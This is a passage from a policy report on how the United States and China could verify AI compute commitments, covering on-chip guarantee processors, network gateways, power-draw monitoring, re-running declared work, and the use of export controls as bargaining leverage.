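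For FlexHEG, this suggests that the two countries should first agree on what the guarantee processors must do and how they communicate, while leaving room for different algorithms. But a TPM mainly protects a computer for its owner or an organisation the owner trusts. A treaty poses a harder problem, because the United States would have to accept a report from a Chinese-made chip in a Chinese government building, which TPM 2.0 did not require.

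### Equipment for checking nuclear weapons

Nuclear rivals have gone further and tested verification equipment at each other's most sensitive sites. In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each set off an underground nuclear explosion at its own test site while scientists from the other country measured it. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping the two countries make progress on arms control.

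The Americans wanted to measure underground nuclear tests with CORRTEX, a method that used a cable in a hole near the explosion. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting these tests to 150 kilotons but had not ratified it, partly because they disagreed over verification. They agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. Their joint verification experiment had let both governments see how the equipment worked before they had to depend on it.

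In 2007, the United Kingdom and Norway began a project closer to FlexHEG. They wanted inspectors to be able to confirm that a container held a nuclear weapon without learning how the weapon worked. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it acquire them, so the project had a real need for secrecy. Engineers from both countries jointly developed an "information barrier", a box that analysed radiation from the container and showed only a green or red light. They kept the electronics simple so that both countries could understand and check them.

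Russian scientists also worked with American laboratories on a device that checked plutonium without displaying the detailed measurements. They demonstrated it in Russia in 2009. This is a closer political precedent than the British and Norwegian project because the two countries were nuclear rivals and the host country built the equipment.

These projects support building a simple prototype and testing it together before negotiating every detail of a treaty. They are weaker evidence that FlexHEG would remain secure, because nuclear inspectors can stay beside a few instruments during a measurement, while a host state would keep thousands of FlexHEG devices for years.

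### Which parts of the obstacle remain

Jointly checked hardware would help most with supply. If owners fitted guarantee processors to 90% of the domestic and legally bought American accelerators in China, the devices would cover about 61% of the country's computing, based on the earlier estimates, compared with 15% in the central case for an American-only feature. Most of the rest would be smuggled chips, whose owners would still have little reason to take part.

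The legal obstacle would shrink because engineers would not need the internal design of an H200, but some of the work would still require licences.

Neither Nvidia nor Huawei could certify a false report on its own. China could also use the guarantee processor to watch for suspicious messages to an Nvidia chip, though a hidden command might look like ordinary data. The processor would not remove a backdoor already inside the chip, and both countries would still depend on the enclosure.

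FlexHEG would be easier to present as a neutral treaty tool than an American tracking system, because American data centres would use it too. Its link to US export controls could still be a problem, especially because Petrie and colleagues list remote licensing and location restrictions among its possible uses. Chinese officials might worry that a later update would add these functions. The verification-only version would reassure them more if its hardware could not stop the accelerator, whatever software was installed on that hardware.

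### How long it would take

Ansari classifies FlexHEG, tamper-resistant metering and treaty-grade attestation as "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Software for checking a chip's location is closer to use. Ansari considers a system that blocks a training run until several governments approve it speculative.

Some early FlexHEG work has produced hardware. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an online forum post, reports funding of about $4 million in November 2024 and a successful demonstration. Petrie and Aarne describe an existing prototype that takes detailed power measurements. This work is still far short of a secure enclosure around a working accelerator. Ansari notes that nobody has manufactured either of the leading designs for on-chip counters or tested them against physical attacks.

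Petrie and Aarne think an independent project costing $10 million to $100 million could develop a working version of the device. Their estimates for its main parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. The time needed depends mostly on whether data centres can add the device to existing accelerators or have to wait for new ones.

| Approach | Development | Spread through data centres | Total | If work began in January 2027 |
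|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add to existing accelerators, if this proves easy | Included in total | Included in total | 2 to 4 years | 2029 to 2031 |
| Build into new accelerators (Petrie and Aarne) | 1 to 4 years | 2.7 to 3.9 years | 3.7 to 7.9 years | 2030 to 2034 |
| Build into new accelerators (Ansari) | 1.5 to 4 years | 4 years | 5.5 to 8 years | 2032 to 2035 |

Ansari rounds the last total to "6 to 8+ years", although the figures add up to 5.5 to 8. The development estimate is the CNAS one mentioned earlier, which assumed that leading chip firms would do the work. A joint project would also need time for negotiations, licences and each country's attempts to break the other's hardware. AI could shorten some of the software work, but it would do less to speed up chip production or the replacement of old accelerators. Petrie and colleagues suggest using at least as much AI computing to check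 the verification software as to write it.

Ansari also warns that chip production may spread to more countries between about 2032 and 2036, which would make it harder to require security features in every advanced chip. That difficulty matters less for a device that China agrees to put on its own accelerators. But more chipmakers would mean more designs to support and more factories to monitor, so the two countries have good reason to begin with a retrofit for existing Nvidia and Ascend chips.

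## Verification equipment placed outside the accelerator

The United States and China could check each other's data centres without relying on features inside the accelerators. Inspectors would record the traffic entering and leaving a site, measure the power its chips draw and repeat a sample of the declared work on separate computers. This would work for Ascend chips and the Nvidia chips China already owns, so it avoids much of the supply problem. Export controls would still affect the choice of accelerators used to repeat the work.

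### Methods that need no secure chip

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, and only one depends on security features inside the accelerator. Two use separate devices, namely network taps, which copy data as it passes along a cable, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. Baker and colleagues count FlexHEG as a kind of network tap. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

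The layers that rely on people could start soonest. Frontier models involve large teams. Google DeepMind, for example, listed 1,254 contributors to Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies send relevant employees on regular visits to an office secured by the verifying state, so that a whistleblower would not stand out. But a government could give forbidden work to a few carefully vetted people, and it would need fewer of them as AI automates more engineering. Chinese employees would also risk breaking their country's secrecy laws, so the two governments would have to agree in advance on what inspectors could ask.

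Inspectors could also limit the speed of the connections leaving each group of accelerators. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips that exchange data quickly among themselves but have only enough outside bandwidth to send text. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, such a group would need about six years to perform 10^25 operations by itself. This method requires no access to the operator's code and probably only minor changes to existing equipment. But better techniques for training across slow connections could defeat it.

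Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include tamper-proof cameras, four include external verification devices and three include re-running declared work. Re-running is the most demanding of these methods but provides the most direct evidence that a declaration is true.

### A record the operator cannot change later

Suppose a Chinese company declares that it uses a data centre only for inference, which means running a trained model to answer customers' requests. The company records this work and gives the United States a hash of the record, so that it can't change the record unnoticed after learning which part inspectors want to see.

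Someone else can repeat the work exactly only if the record is very detailed. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists the model version, the exact text of each request, the software and driver versions, the type and number of chips, how the operator divided work among them, which requests they processed together, and the state of any random-number generator. Even a complete record does not guarantee an identical result, because some operations are unpredictable.

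Equipment on the network would then check that the record matched what the data centre received and sent. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose putting a gateway device on every data cable between the accelerators and the outside world. The device sends the verifying state only hashes of the traffic. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides the light in a fibre, gives the operator a copy of everything the verifying state receives. The operator can therefore confirm that no secrets are leaking, and neither side has to trust the other's processors.

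The gateway also has to stop the operator from hiding messages in ordinary traffic. Data packets contain fields that a sender can fill with almost any number, so the gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers that the two sides generate together. It releases packets on a fixed schedule, which leaves the operator little room to encode messages in their timing.

The operator could still hide information in slight variations in the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token (a word or part of one) could carry about 0.1 hidden bits if inspectors accept answers that match only approximately. A site with 200,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the operator controls every answer.

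A gateway at the edge of the site cannot detect secret training inside it, though it can make the results hard to take out. Taps between servers would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues calculate that the traffic through one tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so the taps would have to keep random samples. Traffic between chips in the same server is even harder to record.

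Nobody had built the gateway when Cankaya and colleagues published the design in June 2026. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits. They expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, because faster versions of the main parts already exist.

### Choosing a sample and repeating it

The verifying state chooses some of the hashes at random, and the operator must produce the original data behind them. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 samples give about a 96% chance of including at least one false record. This chance is the same however many records there are, so checking a very large data centre need not take much more work than checking a small one.

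A trusted cluster then repeats the sampled work. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the verifying state supplies and operates the computers, while the host state controls the space around them. The host would monitor every cable, block radio signals and check that nobody left with a storage device. The host's models and data would enter the cluster, but the verifying state should learn only whether the results matched. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order" and recommends starting work on it early.

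To check a training run, inspectors would choose two consecutive checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model. The cluster would repeat the training from the earlier checkpoint and compare the result with the later one. If a run of 10^25 operations had 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, repeating one interval would take 100 accelerators about three days.

An operator could try to forge the training record. Baker and colleagues describe joining parts of different training runs, which would leave errors only at the joins, where a random sample would probably miss them. Inspectors would therefore need tests that take little enough computation to run on every interval. The operator could also submit code that copied in a finished model hidden in the data instead of training one. Possible defences include requiring a random order for the training data and testing each checkpoint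 for memorization of the most recently used data. Researchers have done only limited experiments on these defences.

### Why honest results can differ

Accelerators round numbers as they calculate, and different designs round at different points. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give a simple example:

65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001

Different chips can give different answers to the same calculation. When adding a set of large and small numbers whose correct sum is 0.002, Nvidia's A100 gives 0.0020, but its L40S gives 0 because it loses the small numbers when adding them to the large ones. Across a whole model, such differences can change the final answer. Inspectors who allow for them give a dishonest operator room to hide things, but an honest operator could fail if inspectors demand an exact match.

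For inference on Nvidia chips, inspectors can often demand an exact match. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that chips of the same model produced bit-for-bit identical results when they ran the same software with the same settings. The exceptions came from software that added numbers in whatever order they arrived. One major software update also changed the AI model's internal values by 1% to 5%.

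The trusted cluster may not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that exactly reproduced the main calculations of a small language model on four types of Nvidia accelerator, including the H100. Other researchers have built exact software models of the matrix-multiplication circuits that perform most AI computation. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) covers four Nvidia chips, including the Blackwell B200. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) covers three AMD designs and concludes that software settings cannot make different devices give matching results.

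Training is harder to repeat exactly because it uses more operations whose order can vary. Engineers can replace these operations with predictable versions, and Cankaya reports that DeepSeek has already done so for its V4 model. An agreement could require the predictable versions for large training runs.

The gap is bigger for Ascend chips, because no public program appears to reproduce their results exactly. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) explains that the matrix circuits in Huawei's Ascend 910A handle only 16-bit numbers, so software has to approximate 32-bit multiplication. An Nvidia chip running the same model would therefore be unlikely to match an Ascend chip's results exactly.

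### Whose chips go in the trusted cluster

The simplest way to check work done on Ascend chips is to repeat it on Ascend chips. But the United States would then depend on Huawei's hardware to check a Chinese declaration, and a backdoor could make a false result appear to match. American staff would also face a legal problem, because US guidance tolerates analysis of an individual Ascend chip but probably not running a cluster of them. Baker and colleagues suggest also converting the work to run on the verifying state's own hardware and checking that the results roughly agree.

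To check Nvidia chips in China, the United States would want to bring matching accelerators from a supply it controlled. China would probably insist on keeping the verification cluster in its own territory to protect its models, so the accelerators would need export licences. Current US policy allows such licences for H200s but not for Blackwell chips. Inspectors could instead take accelerators at random from Chinese data centres, but China would have had time to tamper with those.

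Verification would at least require few chips. Cankaya estimates that repeating 3,200 typical requests to a large model takes about 3.8 × 10^18 operations. An H100 running at the speed assumed earlier would finish in less than three hours, though a large model might not fit in one chip's memory. A single server could therefore handle many inference checks, and about 100 accelerators could handle some training checks. Licensing so few chips would add almost nothing to China's computing power.

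Using software to imitate the accelerators on server processors could remove the need for a licence to export them. The server processor in Cankaya's cost estimate has a total processing performance of about 860, well below the threshold for US controls on AI chips. Cankaya estimates that daily checks would require 3 to 275 such processors, but says the real number would be at least ten times higher. A specialist whom Baker and colleagues interviewed was much more pessimistic, estimating that imitating an AI chip would cost around 10,000 times as much as using a real one. At that rate, checking 3,200 requests a day would cost as much as running 1,100 H100s continuously. The specialist may have had a fuller simulation in mind, since Cankaya's program copies only the arithmetic.

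Building such a program for Ascend chips looks like the best way to avoid the legal problem. Researchers worked out how Nvidia's and AMD's circuits round numbers by testing them with carefully chosen inputs, a method that does not require a large cluster. An American laboratory could probably do the same with one Ascend chip under the current guidance, then publish the program so that Chinese engineers could check it.

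The START I nuclear arms treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to share data transmitted during missile tests, along with any playback equipment needed to read it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that provides for re-running declared work, cites this example. An AI agreement could similarly require each country to provide a few accelerators of every type it declared.

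China would also need matching chips, including Blackwells, to check American data centres. If the cluster were in the United States, nobody would have to export the chips to China, but China would have to buy them from Nvidia. Its inspectors would then face the same risk with Nvidia's chips that Americans would face with Huawei's.

### Looking for work that nobody declared

Re-running declared work can show that it is genuine, but not that the chips did nothing else. An operator could also claim to have run the same job twice, but use the second run's time for secret training. Power measurements could help reveal this hidden work, because every operation uses energy.

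Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of an H200. From five-second recordings, their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. The program detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even without earlier examples of that disguise. It detected the fourth, which mixed small updates to a model with ordinary inference, only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a test for the brief dip in power at each update raised that rate to at least 98%.

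A program can also learn what the declared work looks like and flag everything else. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this on one H200 running a small model. The monitor detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if that rate held, a site with 100,000 monitored chips would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would therefore have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at the same time.

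The monitor's accuracy also depends on the recordings it learns from. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold could make the monitor miss one kind of disguised training completely. It still detected undisguised training, so a test using only undisguised training would not have revealed the problem. Inspectors would therefore need to control what the chips run during the reference recordings.

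Power is a much weaker guide to how much computing took place. The energy per operation depends on clock speed, number format and even the numbers' values, all of which the operator controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from A100s to calculate how much hidden work a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work.

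Re-running the declared work and imposing the tightest restrictions considered reduced this to 5.9%. If the same percentage applied to the Horinger data centre, with its estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors still could not rule out from power readings alone a hidden run that reached 10^25 operations in about 25 days. The operator would have to spread that run across tens of thousands of busy chips, which would be difficult.

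### Whether export controls cover the equipment

Recording devices and sensors should be much easier to share than accelerators. Optical splitters are ordinary telecommunications parts, and the sensor in both H200 experiments came from Micsig, a company in Shenzhen. The gateway would also need network cards or reprogrammable chips. These should fall below the performance limits for AI chips, although other US controls cover some of the faster reprogrammable chips. The gateway's design is public, so engineers in both countries can discuss it freely.

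Even basic American parts would need an export licence if the data centre's owner were on the Entity List. China could make the components that protect the operator's secrets, but the United States would want to supply the processor that calculates the hashes. An exemption like the existing one for IAEA inspectors' equipment would let American inspectors bring that processor with them.

### External equipment compared with on-chip verification

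| | On-chip verification | External equipment and re-running |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cheap to use once installed, but may require replacing insecure accelerators | Simple devices, but perhaps one for every accelerator, plus a guarded cluster |
| Intrusiveness | Fewer visits, but both states must trust the chip's keys and firmware | Inspectors, cameras and control of every cable, with secret models entering a shared cluster |
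| Readiness | Commercial features exist, but treaty-grade versions need research | Cameras and inspectors are available, sensors have worked on single chips, and the gateway is only a design |
| Dependence on American supply | High, unless Huawei adds its own feature | Low for recording and sensors, but re-running needs matching chips or software that imitates them |

External equipment is the better starting point for China's existing accelerators, mainly because it does not require Nvidia or Huawei to redesign them. On-chip features are also less ready for large training runs than their commercial use might suggest. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing was better suited to checks on a single accelerator than to a whole frontier training run.

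The main political drawback is that China would have to let American inspectors work inside its most important data centres, and the United States would have to do the same for Chinese inspectors. The inspectors would also need to keep checking for hidden cables and radio transmitters, since the gateway is useful only if all the traffic passes through it.

Baker and colleagues expect on-chip verification to eventually have the smallest margin of error, because the chip has direct access to its own code and data. They consider external devices most suitable when a small amount of undeclared computing is not a major concern, probably early in an agreement. As developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing, a few percent of undeclared computing will become harder to accept.

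## Export controls as leverage in an AI agreement

The United States could offer to relax its chip controls in return for Chinese cooperation on verification. Xi Jinping has reportedly asked for looser controls, so the offer might appeal to China. But Chinese companies have ordered few of the chips they are already allowed to buy, and Washington could not take chips back if China broke the agreement. A licence for a few hundred research chips would be easier to arrange. There is no public sign that the two governments have discussed verification.

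### How the controls entered the official talks

Export controls came up at the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese side objected strongly to American restrictions, including those on AI chips, while the American side raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. The two sides issued no joint statement. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, blame the choice of delegates. They write that the discussion drifted towards politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials.

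President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the talks. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the two leaders had agreed on a dialogue between their governments. The White House made no formal announcement at the time, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. But Trump told Fox News that guardrails were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other".

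The US-China dialogue on AI began in New York on September 20. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry placed it under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, which made it harder to separate AI safety from trade. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Xi visited Washington later that week and that looser chip controls were among his top requests.

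Both governments then announced a continuing AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they did not explain which incidents would count. The official Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), does not mention chips, export controls or verification.

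*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi left their disputes over chips unresolved when they met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives no details of the guardrails.

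| Meeting | What both governments confirmed | What one side or the press reported |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | They held talks on AI risks | China's objections to chip controls, and American concerns about misuse |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The leaders discussed AI, and talks would follow | Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | Xi's request for looser controls, and an agreement to call AI "super intelligence" |
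| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The leaders discussed AI | The agreement on military decisions, and the "minimum guardrails" |

The public proposal for verification in September came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who urged the UN Security Council to build systems through which governments could check each other's commitments. The two governments may have discussed verification in private, but Bessent's agenda for their next round of talks instead covered how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Those talks were still pending on November 17. If Bucknall and colleagues are right that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification than on evaluating models, the governments have started with the harder subject.

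### Tighten, relax, separate or share

Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, wants the United States to tighten them. McGuire thinks China hopes to use American interest in talks to win concessions, according to Domino Theory, a news site that surveyed the debate in May 2026. A larger lead would give the United States time to write the AI rules it considered best and then push China to adopt them. Anthropic also favours tighter controls, arguing that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush their products and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would also gain commercially from tighter controls.

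Bessent supported part of this argument in May, when he said the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were far ahead. Nobody can test that claim, but recent events show that China will keep talking while the United States tightens its controls. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead even though the Commerce Department had announced new restrictions three days earlier. There is no evidence that the restrictions made China offer more.

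Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, warns that publicly denying China technology will make technical discussions harder. McGuire's approach is also a weak source of leverage, because China would have a reason to make concessions only if it expected the United States to relax the controls in return. If Washington's goal is the largest possible lead, it would never want to relax them.

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening the controls in exchange for an AI safety pact. He calls them "an act of aggression" and points out that China has built powerful AI despite them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds reasons to doubt that the controls will keep working, including smuggling and techniques that get more from each chip. Weaker controls would be easier for the United States to give up, but China would also concede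 less to have them removed. Mallaby's trade makes most sense if the controls hurt China now but will hurt it less later, because the United States could then get more in return by offering the concession early.

MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the safety talks. They want technical experts to share methods for finding and reducing risks, with neither side making its actions conditional on the other's. They reject giving China more powerful chips in return for limits on its open-source models. McGuire agrees that the talks should not cover export controls, so their disagreement is mainly about what the United States should do outside the talks.

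Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, supports separation because governments do safety work badly when they treat it as a concession. This argument is stronger for model testing, where a reluctant developer can do the minimum, than for verification. Inspectors can see whether a host has installed a landmark server or a recording device, whatever its motives. Verification is also reciprocal, since few governments would open their data centres without similar access in return.

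Negotiators could not keep export controls out of a verification agreement entirely, because inspectors' equipment, test chips and repairs may all need export licences. They could discuss those licences without reopening the wider debate over chip sales.

Under the 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence, a coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips and restrict their supply to countries outside the agreement. China would help run the controls instead of being their main target. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which China joined in 2004, is a partial precedent. Its members agree on common conditions for nuclear exports, including IAEA safeguards in the countries that receive them.

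Shared controls would be politically difficult for China. In July 2026 it launched an AI cooperation organisation with 29 countries, which it presented as a way to share AI with the developing world. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". That complaint would be awkward for China if it had just agreed to restrict Huawei's exports. The coalition could answer the complaint by supplying chips to any country that accepted verification, but it would then have to let many more countries help write the rules.

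### What each side would give

In a trade of chips for verification, the United States would license exports of accelerators to China, and China would let inspectors enter its data centres and install equipment there. The benefit to the United States would depend on whether the agreement also covered Chinese-made accelerators.

The table uses the earlier estimates of computing inside China, in millions of H100-equivalents. It assumes that the United States delivers 750,000 H200s, that owners verify 90% of the eligible computing, and that smuggled chips, A100s, A800s and AMD chips stay outside the system.

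| Agreement | Total in China | Verified | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 2.02 | 0 | 2.02 |
| H200s in return for verifying American chips | 2.77 | 0.98 | 1.79 |
| H200s in return for verifying American and Chinese chips | 2.77 | 1.79 | 0.98 |

If the agreement covered only American chips, the United States would increase China's computing by 37% but reduce the unverified amount by only about 11%. Including Chinese chips would cut the unverified amount by just over half. The United States should therefore treat access to Ascend chips as the main concession it seeks.

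China would want more than the chips, because American data centres hold far more computing power than its own. The obvious request would be equal access to American sites, which might matter more to Chinese officials than the H200s because it would give them information they cannot buy.

### Whether the United States could take the chips back

If China stopped cooperating, it could expel the inspectors in a day and keep every accelerator it had received. Washington could stop further sales, but the chips China already had would keep working. A ban on spare parts would have little effect, because only about 3,400 of 750,000 chips would need replacing each year at the 0.45% rate in the study mentioned earlier.

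The United States could reduce the loss by sending the H200s in ten batches of 75,000, each after a successful round of checks. China would then risk losing the remaining batches if it broke the agreement. Even one batch could perform 10^25 operations in about four days at the speed assumed earlier, so this method would not prevent a forbidden run. But China's largest existing sites could already do the same, so the first batch would not give it a new ability.

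A remote off switch would solve the American problem, but it would let Washington disable China's chips, which is what China fears most. Negotiators could avoid this by offering rented computing instead. Under the November 2026 rule, the United States could license large amounts of computing at verified sites in a country such as Malaysia. If China broke the agreement, Washington could tell the operators to stop serving Chinese customers, and operators that wanted more American chips would have good reason to comply. China would have less control over rented computing than over chips it owned, so it would probably offer less in return.

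The United States might also break the agreement. Its policy on chip sales to China has changed direction several times since April 2025, and Congress may soon change it again. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably fear that China would reveal where its accelerators were and then lose the promised deliveries after an American election. The agreement could limit this risk by starting with checks that reveal little and adding more intrusive ones as the chips arrived.

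### Whether China still wants American chips

Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for H200s while it tried to develop its own chips. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) had also reported in September that licensed chips were not selling. This is hard to reconcile with Xi's reported request for looser controls, unless China wanted something other than H200s.

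The United States could offer to sell China Blackwell chips. Chinese buyers have paid smugglers for them, which is better evidence of demand than any official statement. But if Congress passes the ban, a president would need an exemption or a change in the law to offer them. The United States could also offer high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei is short of. Chipmaking machines might be worth even more to Beijing because they would reduce its future need for American chips, which is also why the United States would be least willing to sell them.

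Chinese companies and the Chinese government may also want different things. A company training a model this year would benefit from buying faster chips immediately. The government has tried to protect demand for Huawei's products and might see a large delivery from Nvidia as a threat to that policy. An American offer that appealed to the companies could therefore fail to persuade the officials who would decide about verification.

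### Reward or dependence

China might see even a generous supply of chips as a way to keep it dependent on the US. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who says China would not accept "compliance frameworks defined unilaterally by the US". Cai supports mutual exchanges on safety incidents and testing methods, so the objection is to the US setting the rules alone.

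If Nvidia's chips carried verification features and Huawei's did not, a Chinese company could avoid inspection by buying from Huawei. That would help Huawei's sales and leave more of China's computing unchecked. Applying the same rules to both companies' chips would remove that incentive, and applying them in American data centres would make the agreement look less like a condition for selling chips to China.

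China could also find the trade easier to accept if it did not have to buy anything. For example, the United States could agree to license a set number of chips and let China decide how many to order. China would get the looser controls it has asked for without giving up its own chip industry. The drawback is that suspending the licences would not hurt China if it had not ordered any chips.

### A licence for research samples

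A smaller exchange could help both countries develop verification before they decide on a larger trade. Chinese auditors might need 300 accelerators of one design to open and photograph, as in the earlier example. Another 100 could rerun samples of declared work, and 100 more could go to laboratories that try to forge attestations. At $30,000 each, these 500 chips would cost $15 million.

The 500 chips would add about 0.025% to the computing power in China. Together they would need about 19 months to perform 10^25 operations, and the 200 left intact after the audit would need about four years. Inspectors could check those 200 regularly and collect the remains of the other 300.

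Current policy allows case-by-case licences for H200s, so a trial with that chip would need no new law. Blackwells would need an exemption, which lawmakers could model on the existing licence exceptions for IAEA inspectors' equipment. In return, Huawei could supply Ascend chips to an American laboratory, which would need clear permission from the Commerce Department to run them as a group.

Chinese engineers could learn something about Nvidia's designs from the samples, and perhaps how to defeat the verification features. The risk to the designs is modest, since smugglers have already brought many Blackwell chips into China. Finding ways to defeat the features is partly the purpose of the trial, because both countries need to know whether a determined state can break them before relying on them.

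This plan would suit people who disagree about the larger controls. It would barely affect the American lead that McGuire wants to protect, and it resembles the technical exchanges that Sheehan and the Brookings commentary recommend. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has called a sweeping US-China framework unrealistic and prefers narrow work on shared risks, although Xiao's examples do not include chips. The exchange could prepare for a trade but not replace one, because it would give China little reason to make concessions elsewhere.

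### The argument from time

Verification is easier while few factories can make advanced accelerators, because inspectors can count the chips as they leave. TSMC still dominates production. Ansari expects production to spread to more countries from about 2032, which may be before the jointly built devices described earlier are widespread. A delay of a few years could therefore use up most of the time when production is easy to monitor.

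Export controls may lengthen or shorten that period, depending on what they restrict. Controls on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory make it harder for China to produce accelerators, so they help keep production concentrated. Huawei's output is still small by world standards, and Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. Controls on finished chips, however, leave Chinese customers with fewer alternatives to Huawei, which gives Huawei more money to expand.

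Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. They would also say this to discourage new restrictions, so their opinion is weak evidence by itself.

When the United States reopened H20 sales to China in 2025, Beijing restricted imports, and it was slow to accept H200s in 2026. If export controls alone had caused China's drive for self-sufficiency, it should have bought more when they eased. Chinese officials may have decided after 2022 that they could never again rely on American supplies. In that case the controls did speed up China's effort, but lifting them now would not slow it much.

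If the United States wanted only to keep chip production concentrated, it would keep restricting exports of chipmaking machines but allow more sales of finished chips to China. This would disappoint McGuire, because China would have more computing power, and probably Beijing, because China would remain dependent on imported chips. It also might not work if Chinese officials continued to limit imports.

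Inspectors could still count chips if TSMC lost its dominance. If Huawei and a few other Chinese companies made most of the new chips, inspectors could monitor their factories along with TSMC's. This would require China's permission, but the United States would not have to supply any American chips. The two governments could start by exchanging production records. The longer they waited, the less useful those records would be, because neither government could be sure how many accelerators the other had made before the counting began.
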